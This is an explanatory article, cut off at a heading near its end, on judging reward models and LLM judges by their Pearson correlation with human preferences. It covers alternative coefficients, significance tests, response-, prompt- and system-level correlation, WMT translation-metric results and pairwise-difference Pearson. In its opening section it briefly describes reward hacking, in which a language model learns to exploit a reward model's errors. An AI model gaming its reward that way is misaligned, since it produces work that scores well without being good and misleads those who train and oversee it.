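# Comparing reward models and LLM judges by their Pearson correlation with human preferences, and testing whether the differences are real

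## Evaluators, human preferences and the correlation between them

Reward models and LLM judges are automatic evaluators, which assess the output of AI models in place of human raters. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to give responses numerical scores, usually so that they can use those scores to train a language model. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a response or choose between responses. Older text metrics are also automatic evaluators. One example is BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference translation.

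To check an evaluator, researchers collect human assessments of a set of items, run the evaluator on the same items and calculate how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. They usually measure this with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. When several evaluators are available, they commonly adopt the one with the highest r.

The choice of evaluator matters most in training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which is to collect preference data, fit a reward model, and then optimise a policy (the language model under training) against it. Usually, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns scores s such that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. Only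 the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to another score. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. This problem predates reward models in their present form. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers once trained text generators directly on word-overlap metrics, and the generators learned to produce non-fluent text with high scores.

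LLM judges need no training of their own. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging, which scores one response at a time, from pairwise judging, which chooses between two responses, and listwise judging, which ranks a whole set. These methods can give inconsistent results. For example, a judge that scores one response 5 and another 4 may still choose the second in a pairwise comparison.

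Human preference data also come as scores or as choices. In SummEval, a widely used set of machine-written news summaries, five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one. The site had collected more than a million votes by late 2024. Ratings can be used directly to compute a correlation, but a vote gives only a two-valued label, which limits how high r can be.

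### How common the practice is

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases and found 134 studies that used an LLM judge on a clinical or health task. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The reviewers took a correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts from 13 of the studies, Pearson's in ten cases and Spearman's rank correlation in three. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69 and a mean of 0.68. Correlation is thus one of the standard ways to validate a judge, but the review also gathered 13 studies with a plain agreement rate and ten with Cohen's kappa.

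The results of those 13 studies are not a sound basis for ranking judges. GPT-4 reached 0.92 in a test of clinical interviewing skills, while the newer GPT-4o reached only 0.483 on counselling responses, where the criteria were more subjective. The tasks, experts and responses all differed. Comparing two evaluators requires the same items and the same human scores for both.

Studies that do meet this condition often find that the candidates' correlations are very close. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers, each scored by three human annotators. The top four correlations were 0.880, 0.879, 0.879 and 0.874. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) compared ten configurations of OpenAI models to choose a judge for a platform on which clinicians practise difficult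 conversations with a simulated patient. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall r, 0.774, but they adopted GPT-5.4, at 0.759, because of its results across the separate skills and because its scores were closest to the human ones, with a mean absolute error of 0.106 against 0.108 for GPT-4.1. It is hard to tell from these figures alone whether GPT-4.1's lead of 0.015 in correlation or GPT-5.4's lead of 0.002 in error would hold on a new set of conversations.

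The same difficulty is easier to see in counts than in percentages. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build 3D scenes, compared three judges with the majority preference of human reviewers on 147 pairs. It reports that GPT-5.6-terra was the best aligned, with 82.99% agreement against 77.55% for the runner-up, a difference of eight pairs (122 against 114).

### Computing Pearson's r

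For n items with evaluator scores x₁ … xₙ and human scores y₁ … yₙ, and with x̄ and ȳ for the two means,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ].

The numerator grows when responses above the evaluator's average are also above the human average, and shrinks when responses are above one average and below the other. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. The correlation r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. If an evaluator gives every response the same score, the denominator is zero and r is undefined.

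Suppose a human rates five responses on a scale from 0 to 5. Judge 1 uses the same scale, and judge 2 gives marks out of 100.

| Response | Human | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 62 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 64 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 66 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 98 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 70 |

The human deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Judge 1's deviations are −2, 0, −1, 1 and 2, and their squares also add up to 10. Multiplying the human and Judge 1 deviations for each response and adding the products gives 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9, so r = 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.90. Judge 2's deviations are −10, −8, −6, −4 and 28, and their squares add up to 1,000. The products with the human deviations add up to 20 + 8 + 0 − 4 + 56 = 80, so r = 80/√(10 × 1,000) = 0.80.

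Judge 1 correlates with the human at r1h = 0.90 and judge 2 at r2h = 0.80, a difference of 0.10. The two judges also correlate with each other, at r12 = 78/100 = 0.78. Judge 1 ranks first if evaluators are ranked by their correlation with the human.

### What a shift or a stretch does to r

Now let judge 1 turn stricter and take one point off every response, so that its scores become 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4. Its mean falls by one point as well, every deviation stays where it was, and r is still 0.90. If it multiplies every score by 20 instead, each deviation grows twentyfold. The numerator then grows by a factor of 20 and so does the denominator, and the factor cancels. In general, replacing x by a + bx leaves r unchanged for any a and any positive b. (A negative b only flips the sign, which is why researchers reverse the scores of metrics that count errors.)

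Therefore, r does not measure agreement on the score itself. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) accordingly treats a strong correlation as necessary but not sufficient for agreement between graders. Han and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points below humans, which could reach r = 0.95 and still have a Cohen's kappa of only 0.45. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of LLM judges that run on local machines, reports two other measures alongside the correlations to catch such an offset. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between judge and human. Signed bias is the average difference with its sign kept, which shows whether the judge is too harsh or too generous. Judge 1's original scores have an error of 0.4 and a bias of 0. After the shift, the error is 1.0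 and the bias is −1.0, while r is unchanged.

Whether the offset matters depends on how the scores are used. A developer who generates ten responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same one whatever constant the judge adds. With a fixed pass mark, however, the constant can change whether a response passes. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, checks its judge separately on the pass/fail decision, because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the threshold. For reward models, it is an advantage that a shift does not affect Pearson correlation, because their zero point is arbitrary.

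### Other coefficients

Several other measures compete with r, and on the five responses above they do not all favour the same judge.

| Measure | What it counts | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | How nearly the scores lie on a rising straight line | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Spearman's ρ | The same, after ranks replace the scores | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | Pairs in the human order minus pairs in the reverse order, as a share of all pairs | 0.80 | 1.00 |
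| Pairwise accuracy | Pairs in the human order, as a share of all pairs | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's κ | Exact matches of category, beyond what chance would produce | 0.50 | No shared scale |

Without ties, Spearman's coefficient is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)], where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Judge 1 swaps responses B and C, so two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, which gives ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Of the ten pairs that five responses form, Judge 1 orders nine as the humans do and reverses one, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80 and pairwise accuracy is 9/10. When there are no ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two measures always rank evaluators in the same order. Pairwise accuracy is the easiest to explain and suits data that consist of choices. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses accuracy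 as its main measure and also reports Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients.

Cohen's kappa is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items that the two raters put in the same category and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each uses each category. Judge 1 matches the human on three of five responses and would match on one of five by chance, so κ = (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.50. After the one-point shift that left r at 0.90, κ drops to 0.05. The correction for chance can be large when most items fall into one category. In one study cited in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, the judge and experts agreed on 80% of items, but κ was 0.59. Some teams choose their judge by kappa for this reason. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), which tests deployed AI applications, compared eight candidate judges mainly by kappa and used other measures as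 secondary checks. However, kappa requires the human and the evaluator to use the same categories, and a reward model's raw scores are not sorted into categories.

Judge 2 puts all five responses in the right order and wins on every rank-based measure, but it loses on r because it gives the first four almost the same mark and then jumps 32 points. Rank-based measures and r can also give different results for real evaluators. *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) examines two metrics, AMBER and TerrorCat, that scored Spanish-to-English translation systems in a 2012 competition. Both had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the human scores, the joint highest of all the metrics, but their Pearson correlations were 0.881 for AMBER and 0.971 for TerrorCat. Most of the difference came from a single outlier, the system that humans had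 rated lowest.

Graham and Baldwin took the example as a sign that Pearson's coefficient is the more sensitive of the two. It also supports a more cautious reading, because a preference that rests on one bad system is weak evidence of how the metrics handle the other systems.

### The move to Pearson in translation research

Machine translation researchers have compared evaluators in public for longer than most. Their annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) includes a contest in which metric developers score the outputs of translation systems and the organisers correlate those scores with human judgments. Until 2013 the main measure for whole systems was Spearman's coefficient. *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2014) replaced it with Pearson's because many systems had nearly equal human scores, and even a good metric could easily put two of them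 in the wrong order. Spearman's coefficient penalises such a swap as heavily as a swap of two systems that are adjacent in rank but far apart in score. In the example of the five responses, if the human had given response B 2.9 instead of 2, almost level with C, judge 1's r would have risen from 0.90 to 0.96 despite its swap of the two, while its ρ would have stayed at 0.90.

Macháček and Bojar knew that r also penalises an evaluator whose scores follow the human ones along a curve. They thought the risk was small because the systems were of comparable quality and most curves are nearly straight over a short range. That reasoning holds less well when one system is far worse than the others, as in the case of AMBER and TerrorCat. The switch from Spearman to Pearson correlation did affect the 2014 rankings of metrics for translation into English, where UPC-STOUT was second by average Spearman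 correlation and fourth by average Pearson correlation.

The contest kept Kendall's τ for single sentences. The 2013 rules excluded every pair to which a metric gave equal scores, so a metric could improve its result by scoring hard pairs as ties. From 2014, those pairs counted in the denominator, which removed this advantage.

Little of this experience seems to have reached research on reward models. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in titles and abstracts, such as "metric" for one field and "reward" or "policy" for the other. Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to another. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other papers on rewards and reinforcement learning, and 62.2% were to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on metrics. Gehrmann concedes that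 keyword matching is crude, so the exact percentages should be read with caution, but the pattern held in every year and in smaller samples of 100 or 200 papers.

Gehrmann also gives an example of a problem caused by the separation. The developers of a multilingual reward-model benchmark concluded that hard translation pairs needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on those pairs. It picked the better translation 86% of the time for English-to-Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% against 77% for Chinese-to-English. CometKiwi is therefore no general replacement, but the benchmark should have included it as a baseline.

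### Sample, null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

A sample is the set of items that both the humans and the evaluator have assessed. The population is the much larger set those items could have come from, such as all the responses a chatbot's users might receive. A developer wants to know the correlation in the population but has only the correlation in the sample, which would be different with other items. In a small sample, it can be far from the population's. Without response E in the example, judge 1's correlation would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 and judge 2's would have risen from 0.80 to 1.00, putting judge 2 ahead.

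A null hypothesis is a statement about the population that a test is designed to refute, usually that some effect is absent. For a choice between two evaluators, the relevant null hypothesis is that both have the same correlation with human scores in the population, so any gap in the sample is due to chance. Saying that either correlation exceeds zero is a different and much weaker claim than saying that the two differ. Graham and Baldwin proposed using the Williams test to compare the correlations because it accounts for both evaluators having scored the same items.

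The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the sample, assuming the null hypothesis is true. With p = 0.03, two equally good evaluators would show such a gap in 3 of 100 samples. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the evaluators are equally good, and a high p-value does not prove that they are, since a real difference can still give a high p-value when the sample is small.

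A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the population value in 95% of repeated samples. For the judge they adopted, Hasan and colleagues report an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.746, with an interval from 0.640 to 0.830. This coefficient is related to r but, unlike r, falls when scores are too high or too low. The interval is more than ten times as wide as GPT-4.1's lead of 0.015 in r over that judge. The comparison is only suggestive, because both judges scored the same conversations and so share some of the chance variation from sampling. Settling whether the lead is real would require calculating a confidence interval for the difference itself and checking whether it contains zero.

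## Correlating single responses, pairs of responses or whole systems

Unlike in the five-response example, evaluation data usually come from several systems answering the same set of prompts, so every response belongs to one system and one prompt. Researchers can correlate the evaluator's scores with the human scores over all responses, separately for each prompt, or over the systems' average scores. The results can differ so much that each method gives a different evaluator the highest correlation.

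### Three levels of correlation

Let N systems each answer M prompts. xᵢⱼ is the evaluator's score for system i's response to prompt j, yᵢⱼ is the human score for the same response, and Corr is Pearson's r.

- Response-level: r_resp = Corr of (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) over all N × M responses
- Within-prompt: r_prompt = (1/M) Σⱼ [Corr of (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) over the N responses to prompt j]
- System-level: r_sys = Corr of (x̄ᵢ, ȳᵢ) over the N systems, where x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ are system i's average scores across the M prompts

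In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) use the within-prompt and system-level formulas, the usual ones in summarization research, and mention the response-level formula as an alternative. They point out that the within-prompt figure is an average of correlations and so not strictly a correlation. Translation researchers use the term "segment level" for both the pooled and the within-prompt calculation, a segment being the sentence or passage to translate. A published segment-level correlation is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows how the scores were grouped.

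The levels also differ in how many points the correlation uses. The three datasets that Deutsch and colleagues analysed contain 58 systems and 48 inputs, 16 systems and 100 inputs, and 25 systems and 100 inputs. The second dataset has 1,600 summaries, but a system-level correlation on it uses only 16 points, so one poor system can have a large influence, as with AMBER and TerrorCat.

The made-up scores below show how the levels can give different results. Three systems, P, Q and R, each answer two prompts. A human and three evaluators score the six responses.

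| Prompt | System | Human | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | Q | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | R | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | P | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Q | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | R | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Response-level r | | | **0.93** | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Within-prompt r | | | 0.00 | **0.87** | 0.22 |
| System-level r | | | 0.00 | 0.87 | **1.00** |

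Evaluator 1, like the human, gives high scores to the answers to prompt 1 and low scores to the answers to prompt 2. This alone gives it a response-level r of 0.93, although it doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Evaluator 2 correctly puts P last on both prompts and ties Q with R. Its response-level r is only 0.23 because it gives the two prompts identical scores, missing the large difference between them.

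Evaluator 3 scores every response wrongly. Its errors are −2, −2 and −5 on prompt 1 and +2, +2 and +5 on prompt 2, so they cancel when averaged over the prompts. Its average scores for P, Q and R are therefore 4, 5 and 6, the same as the human averages. Real errors do not cancel this neatly, but averaging over many prompts still shrinks errors that vary from response to response. It does not remove a consistent bias for or against a particular system. An evaluator can therefore have a high system-level correlation even if its scores for single responses are unreliable.

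The relevant level depends on the evaluator's purpose. A developer deciding which of several models to release needs each model's average score to be right. Someone who generates ten responses to a prompt and keeps the best needs the responses to each prompt ranked correctly. Response-level correlation is suitable when scores from different prompts have to be comparable, for example when a company flags every chatbot answer that scores below a fixed mark for human review.

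### Opposite rankings at WMT25

This kind of disagreement occurred with real evaluators in the 2025 translation contest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 evaluators, including 12 general-purpose LLMs that the organisers prompted to act as judges. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs that had a human reference translation. Ranks are in brackets, and evaluators can share a rank if the organisers' significance tests did not separate them.

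| Evaluator | Consults the reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| TASER, with reference | Yes | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| TASER, without reference | No | 0.833 (2) | 0.499 (16) |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 (6) | 0.553 (3) |

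The last three rows are old baselines. The metric chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, while YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words. These three baselines took the first three places for single segments. GPT-4.1 ranked first for whole systems but eighteenth for segments, and Claude 4 ranked second for systems but thirty-first for segments.

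Both columns report agreement on pairwise comparisons, not Pearson correlations. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well the evaluator and humans agree on which of two systems is better and how certain that is. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source that the evaluator orders, or ties, as the human annotator did. The reversal is therefore unlikely to come from a change in the type of coefficient.

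The result surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had outranked the baselines in other recent years. They suggested several possible reasons: they had deliberately chosen source texts that were hard to translate, the segments were now as long as paragraphs, each language pair had fewer segments, and the languages were more varied. They also replaced soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy, and the system-level results barely changed (GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849 and YiSi-1 went from 0.791 to 0.795).

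The table suggests that another part of the explanation is the reference, which the three baselines used and the LLM judges did not. TASER, an evaluator that runs on OpenAI's o3 model, was entered both with and without the reference. With it, TASER scored 0.050 higher at the segment level, close to YiSi-1, but only 0.013 higher at the system level. A reference seems to help most with single translations, where there is no averaging to remove the judge's errors. The baselines also depend on the reference being good. Lavie and colleagues compared languages in which human annotators ranked the reference above all the machine translations with languages in which they ranked it fairly low. The system-level results of chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 were about 0.15 lower where the reference was poor, while GPT-4.1's was 0.03 lower. This limits what the WMT25 result implies for chatbots, since open-ended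 questions seldom come with a reference answer.

A year later, the LLM judges led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces the official WMT26 scores for eight language directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 at the segment level and 0.924 at the system level, against 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF. The judges were newer models, but the evaluation had also changed. The segment-level measure was now a form of Pearson correlation. According to the task description from WMT (2026), any references were machine translations that people had corrected, or texts selected or reviewed automatically. Annotators also saw three translations at once while scoring. These changes make it impossible to tell how much of the reversal since 2025 is due to better judges.

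The system-level gap between Gemini and chrF was 0.034, a quarter of the segment-level gap. Small system-level gaps are typical because most evaluators can tell a good system from a bad one over hundreds of texts, so their correlations are all high and close together. The order of close competitors can also depend on the level. TransRubric, the Hunyuan team's own evaluator, ran on the same Gemini model, and its correlation was higher than plain Gemini's for segments (0.744) but slightly lower for systems (0.920).

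### Why pooling is doubtful for reward models

Response-level correlation has a particular weakness when the evaluator is a reward model. Training with the Bradley–Terry formula minimises the loss

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^−(s_w − s_l)) ],

where s_w is the score of the response that people preferred and s_l the score of the other response to the same prompt. Now add a constant c to the score of every response to that prompt. The difference becomes (s_w + c) − (s_l + c) = s_w − s_l, and the loss is the same as before. The constant can be different for each prompt. Human comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore contain no information about whether the scores for one prompt should be higher overall than the scores for another. The network still produces some level for each prompt, but the preference data do not determine it.

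Adding 6 to evaluator 2's three scores for prompt 1 in the table raises its response-level r from 0.23 to 0.97, above evaluator 1's. Subtracting 6 instead lowers it to −0.78. If evaluator 2 is a reward model, neither change affects its training loss. The within-prompt and system-level correlations are 0.87 in all three cases.

Adding the same constant to all the scores leaves r unchanged, but a constant that varies by prompt acts like an extra variable in the pooled data. It may happen to match the differences in human scores between prompts or run opposite to them.

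Such constants do not change which response to a prompt scores highest or which policy earns the highest average reward, because they shift the scores of all responses to that prompt equally. A developer who picks a reward model for its response-level correlation may therefore be selecting for a property that training does not use. The constants do not affect system-level correlation if every system answers every prompt, since each system's average shifts by the same amount. They can distort it when systems answer different prompts, as on a site where visitors type their own questions, because a system that happened to receive prompts with high constants would look better than it is.

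The objection applies less to an LLM judge with a written grading scale, because the scale defines a 4 out of 5 and that definition is supposed to hold across prompts. If the judge grades coding questions generously and poems harshly, that is a fault for anyone who compares scores between the two, and a pooled correlation can reveal it.

### Correlating differences within a prompt

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose a measure that leaves out comparisons between prompts but still uses all the data in one calculation. They start from the fact that Pearson's r is the same whether it is computed on the scores or on all their pairwise differences. With n responses, there are n² differences xᵢ − xₖ and n² differences yᵢ − yₖ, counting each pair in both orders. Both lists have a mean of zero, because every difference appears once with each sign. The variance of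 each list is twice that of the original scores, and the covariance also doubles, so the factors of two cancel in the formula for r.

An ordinary response-level correlation is thus already a correlation over pairs, most of which combine responses to different prompts. In the table of six responses, nine of the 15 pairs mix the two prompts. The WMT24 data that Dilanni and Deutsch used has more than 700 segments per language pair, so fewer than one in 700 pairs of translations are of the same text.

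Their measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), keeps only the pairs from the same prompt:

PDP = Σ (xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ)(yᵢⱼ − yₖⱼ) / √[ Σ (xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ)² · Σ (yᵢⱼ − yₖⱼ)² ],

where each sum runs over all prompts j and all ordered pairs i, k of responses to that prompt. If every prompt has the same number of responses, one gets the same value by subtracting from each score the average for its prompt and then computing an ordinary pooled r. Any constant that a reward model adds to a prompt disappears in the subtraction.

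The three evaluators in the table have PDP values of 0.00, 0.87 and 0.50. Evaluator 3's PDP is well above its within-prompt average of 0.22, which gives equal weight to its correlations of −0.50 on prompt 1 and 0.94 on prompt 2. PDP gives more weight to prompt 2 because the evaluator's scores are further apart there.

This weighting is meant to fix a flaw in within-prompt correlation. Suppose four translations of one sentence have human scores of 0, 0, 0 and −1, the last because of a minor error, and four translations of another sentence have 0, 0, 0 and −25, the last because it isn't a translation at all. Pearson's r rescales both lists to the same pattern, so missing the minor error lowers an evaluator's correlation as much as missing the total failure. PDP keeps the human differences at their original size, so those for the second sentence are 25 times as large as those for the first.

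Dilanni and Deutsch tested the measure with "sentinels", evaluators that lack information needed to judge translations well. One sentinel receives only the source text, so it gives all translations of a text the same score and cannot rank them. On the English-to-German data from WMT24, it still had a pooled correlation of 0.262 and came 13th of 26 evaluators, ahead of the translation metrics CometKiwi (16th, 0.229) and BERTScore (18th, 0.201). The sentinel had learned which texts are hard to translate, which raised its pooled correlation. Its PDP was 0.000, the lowest value in the table.

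Another sentinel takes only the translation as input, so it can detect clumsy language but not a wrong meaning. PDP ranked it 16th, compared with 10th under pooled correlation, 11th under within-prompt correlation and 6th under the pairwise accuracy measure from WMT25. In English-to-Spanish, however, PDP ranked it 7th, higher than pairwise accuracy did. Dilanni and Deutsch consider the Spanish result less reliable because many of the translations had perfect human scores and therefore tied.

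They also treated later rounds of human annotation as evaluators, assuming that a second human should agree with the first better than a program does. On English-to-German data from WMT23, PDP ranked the two extra human rounds first and second. Pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth, and within-prompt correlation ranked them ninth and fifteenth.

A further experiment used the human scores as a perfect evaluator and corrupted them in controlled ways. Adding a random constant to each segment's scores lowered only the pooled correlation, as expected from the algebra. PDP was also robust to random noise in single scores and to a bias for one system, but it was more sensitive to one extreme score than within-prompt correlation or pairwise accuracy were.

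Their own figures suggest that this vulnerability matters in practice. They built artificial evaluators that detect one type of error perfectly and ignore all others. The one for complete non-translations had only 39 cases to find in the English-to-German data, yet its PDP was 0.459, higher than the 0.443 of XCOMET, the best real metric. It ranked near the bottom by pairwise accuracy. The one for punctuation errors, which are numerous and mostly trivial, had a PDP of 0.038 but ranked third by pairwise accuracy. An evaluator can therefore get a high PDP by catching a few very bad translations, which may or may not be what a developer wants. Dilanni and Deutsch recommend inspecting the data for outliers and, if necessary, clipping extreme scores.

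The official segment-level measure at WMT26 is a "screen-based" version of PDP, which presumably means that it compares the translations an annotator saw together. The segment-level scores quoted above from *Hy-MT3* use this measure.

### When the human data are choices

When people only choose between two responses, the evaluator's margin m for each pair is its score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. The margin is positive when the evaluator agrees with the human. If a reward model's margins on four pairs are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, it agrees with the human on three of the four, so its accuracy is 75%.

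Preference datasets often list the preferred response first. The human label is then "first response better" in every row, so its variance is zero and r is undefined. Reversing the order in some of the pairs gives the label two values, but r then depends on which pairs are reversed. For the four margins above, the six ways to reverse two pairs give correlations of 0.64, 0.71 or 0.83, so two teams could report different results for the same reward model and the same pairs.

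The remedy is to count each pair in both orders, as PDP does. A pair with margin m then contributes two points: (m, +1) when the preferred response comes first, and (−m, −1) when it comes second. Both variables have a mean of zero. With K pairs, the products add up to 2Σm, the squared score differences to 2Σm² and the squared labels to 2K. Pearson's formula becomes

r = 2Σm / √(2Σm² · 2K) = (mean of m) / √(mean of m²).

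The correlation is thus the mean margin divided by the root mean square margin. For the four pairs, the mean is 3/4 = 0.75. The squares are 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 1.375 and a root of 1.17, so r = 0.75/1.17 = 0.64. (Counting each pair twice does not double the evidence. There are still four independent items, and any significance test has to treat them as four.)

If the reward model becomes much more confident about the first pair, so that its margin rises from 2 to 10, the mean margin increases to 2.75. The root mean square increases even more, to 5.04, so r falls to 0.55. Accuracy is still 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the human's choice on that pair rises from 88% to over 99.99%, which improves the training loss even though the correlation with human choices has fallen.

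This is because, in the formula, the mean of m² is the square of the mean margin plus the variance of the margins, so for a given mean, r falls as the margins become more unequal. r reaches 1 only if every margin is the same positive number, so a reward model that gives obvious pairs larger margins than close ones cannot reach 1, even if it never makes a mistake.

How far below 1 it must stay depends on the distribution of its margins. Suppose that the differences between the scores of two responses follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model orders every pair as humans do. Each margin is then the absolute value of a difference. The mean absolute value of such a variable is σ√(2/π) and the root mean square is σ, so

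r = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

An LLM judge that only picks one response from each pair has margins of +1 or −1. Their root mean square is 1, and r equals the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. A judge with 90% accuracy therefore has r = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, the same correlation as the flawless reward model.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | r |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, margins 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% | 0.64 |
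| Reward model, margins 10, 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% | 0.55 |
| Judge, verdicts only | 75% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, normally distributed differences | 100% | 0.80 |
| Judge, verdicts only | 90% | 0.80 |

The distortion can favour either side. Among the evaluators with 75% accuracy, the first reward model has a higher r than the judge because its one mistake has a small margin, and r falls less when a wrong answer has a small margin. A correlation with binary choices depends on both the evaluator's accuracy and the distribution of its scores. It can still be useful for comparing two reward models whose margins have similar distributions, but it is poorly suited to comparing a reward model with a judge. Pairwise accuracy does not have this problem, and benchmarks of reward models such as PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) report it for human choices.

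### Yes-or-no ratings and graded preferences

The same caution applies when humans answer yes or no about a single response. Gehrmann's paper also compares LLM judges with a fine-tuned metric on SEAHORSE, a collection of machine-written summaries in six languages. Annotators had answered questions about each summary, such as whether the source article supports everything in it. The metric, which was fine-tuned on ratings of this kind, had higher correlations with the annotators' answers than the LLM judges did.

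Part of such a lead can come from the form of the output. Suppose that summaries fall into four equally common groups, in which humans answer yes 95%, 65%, 35% and 5% of the time. An evaluator that identifies the groups perfectly and reports these probabilities has a correlation of 0.67 with the individual answers. One that identifies them equally well but reports only "yes" for the first two groups and "no" for the others has a correlation of 0.60. Both are right 80% of the time if the probabilities are rounded to yes or no at 50%, so the difference of 0.07 comes entirely from rounding.

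A fine-tuned metric produces a graded score and learns from training on the same kind of ratings how often annotators say yes. A judge that answers in one word or on a short scale is at a disadvantage in r that may have little to do with its ability to assess summaries. Gehrmann's conclusion may still be right, since a fine-tuned metric may well be better at a task it was trained for. A fairer comparison would use the judge's probability of answering yes, where available, or also report a measure that depends only on the order of the scores.

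Graded preferences remove much of the difficulty. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset that NVIDIA researchers released in 2024, annotators indicated whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better. Code these strengths as g = 1, 2 and 3. With each pair in both orders, the correlation is

r = Σ m·g / √(Σm² · Σg²).

If every g is 1, this reduces to the margin formula. Otherwise, a reward model with unequal margins can reach r = 1 if its margins are proportional to the human strengths. Suppose the strengths for the four pairs are 3, 2, 1 and 1. The reward model with margins 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 then has r = 8/√(5.5 × 15) = 0.88 instead of 0.64, because its largest margin is on the pair with the strongest human preference and its mistake is on a pair that the human found close. If the strengths are 1, 2, 1 and 3 instead, the mistake falls on the clearest pair and r drops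 to 0.33. Pairwise accuracy is 75% in both cases.

The reward model's maximum r also rises, from 0.80 to about 0.94, if the three strengths are equally common and its normally distributed differences put every pair in the right order and category. The judge that gives only verdicts now has the lower maximum, about 0.93 even with perfect accuracy, because its verdicts don't show how much better one response is than the other.

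Coding the strengths as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" equals the step from "better" to "much better", but annotators may not use the words that way. Training a reward model only on which response won also doesn't directly train it to match its margins to those steps. A very large margin can still lower r. With a margin of 10 on the first pair and strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 1, r is 0.82 rather than 0.88.

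## How errors in human labels and evaluator scores lower correlations

People who rate the same response often disagree, and one person may rate it differently on another day. An LLM judge can also give a different score when it is run again. Random errors of either kind lower r, which is called attenuation. They limit how high any evaluator's correlation can go and shrink the gaps between evaluators.

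### The attenuation formula

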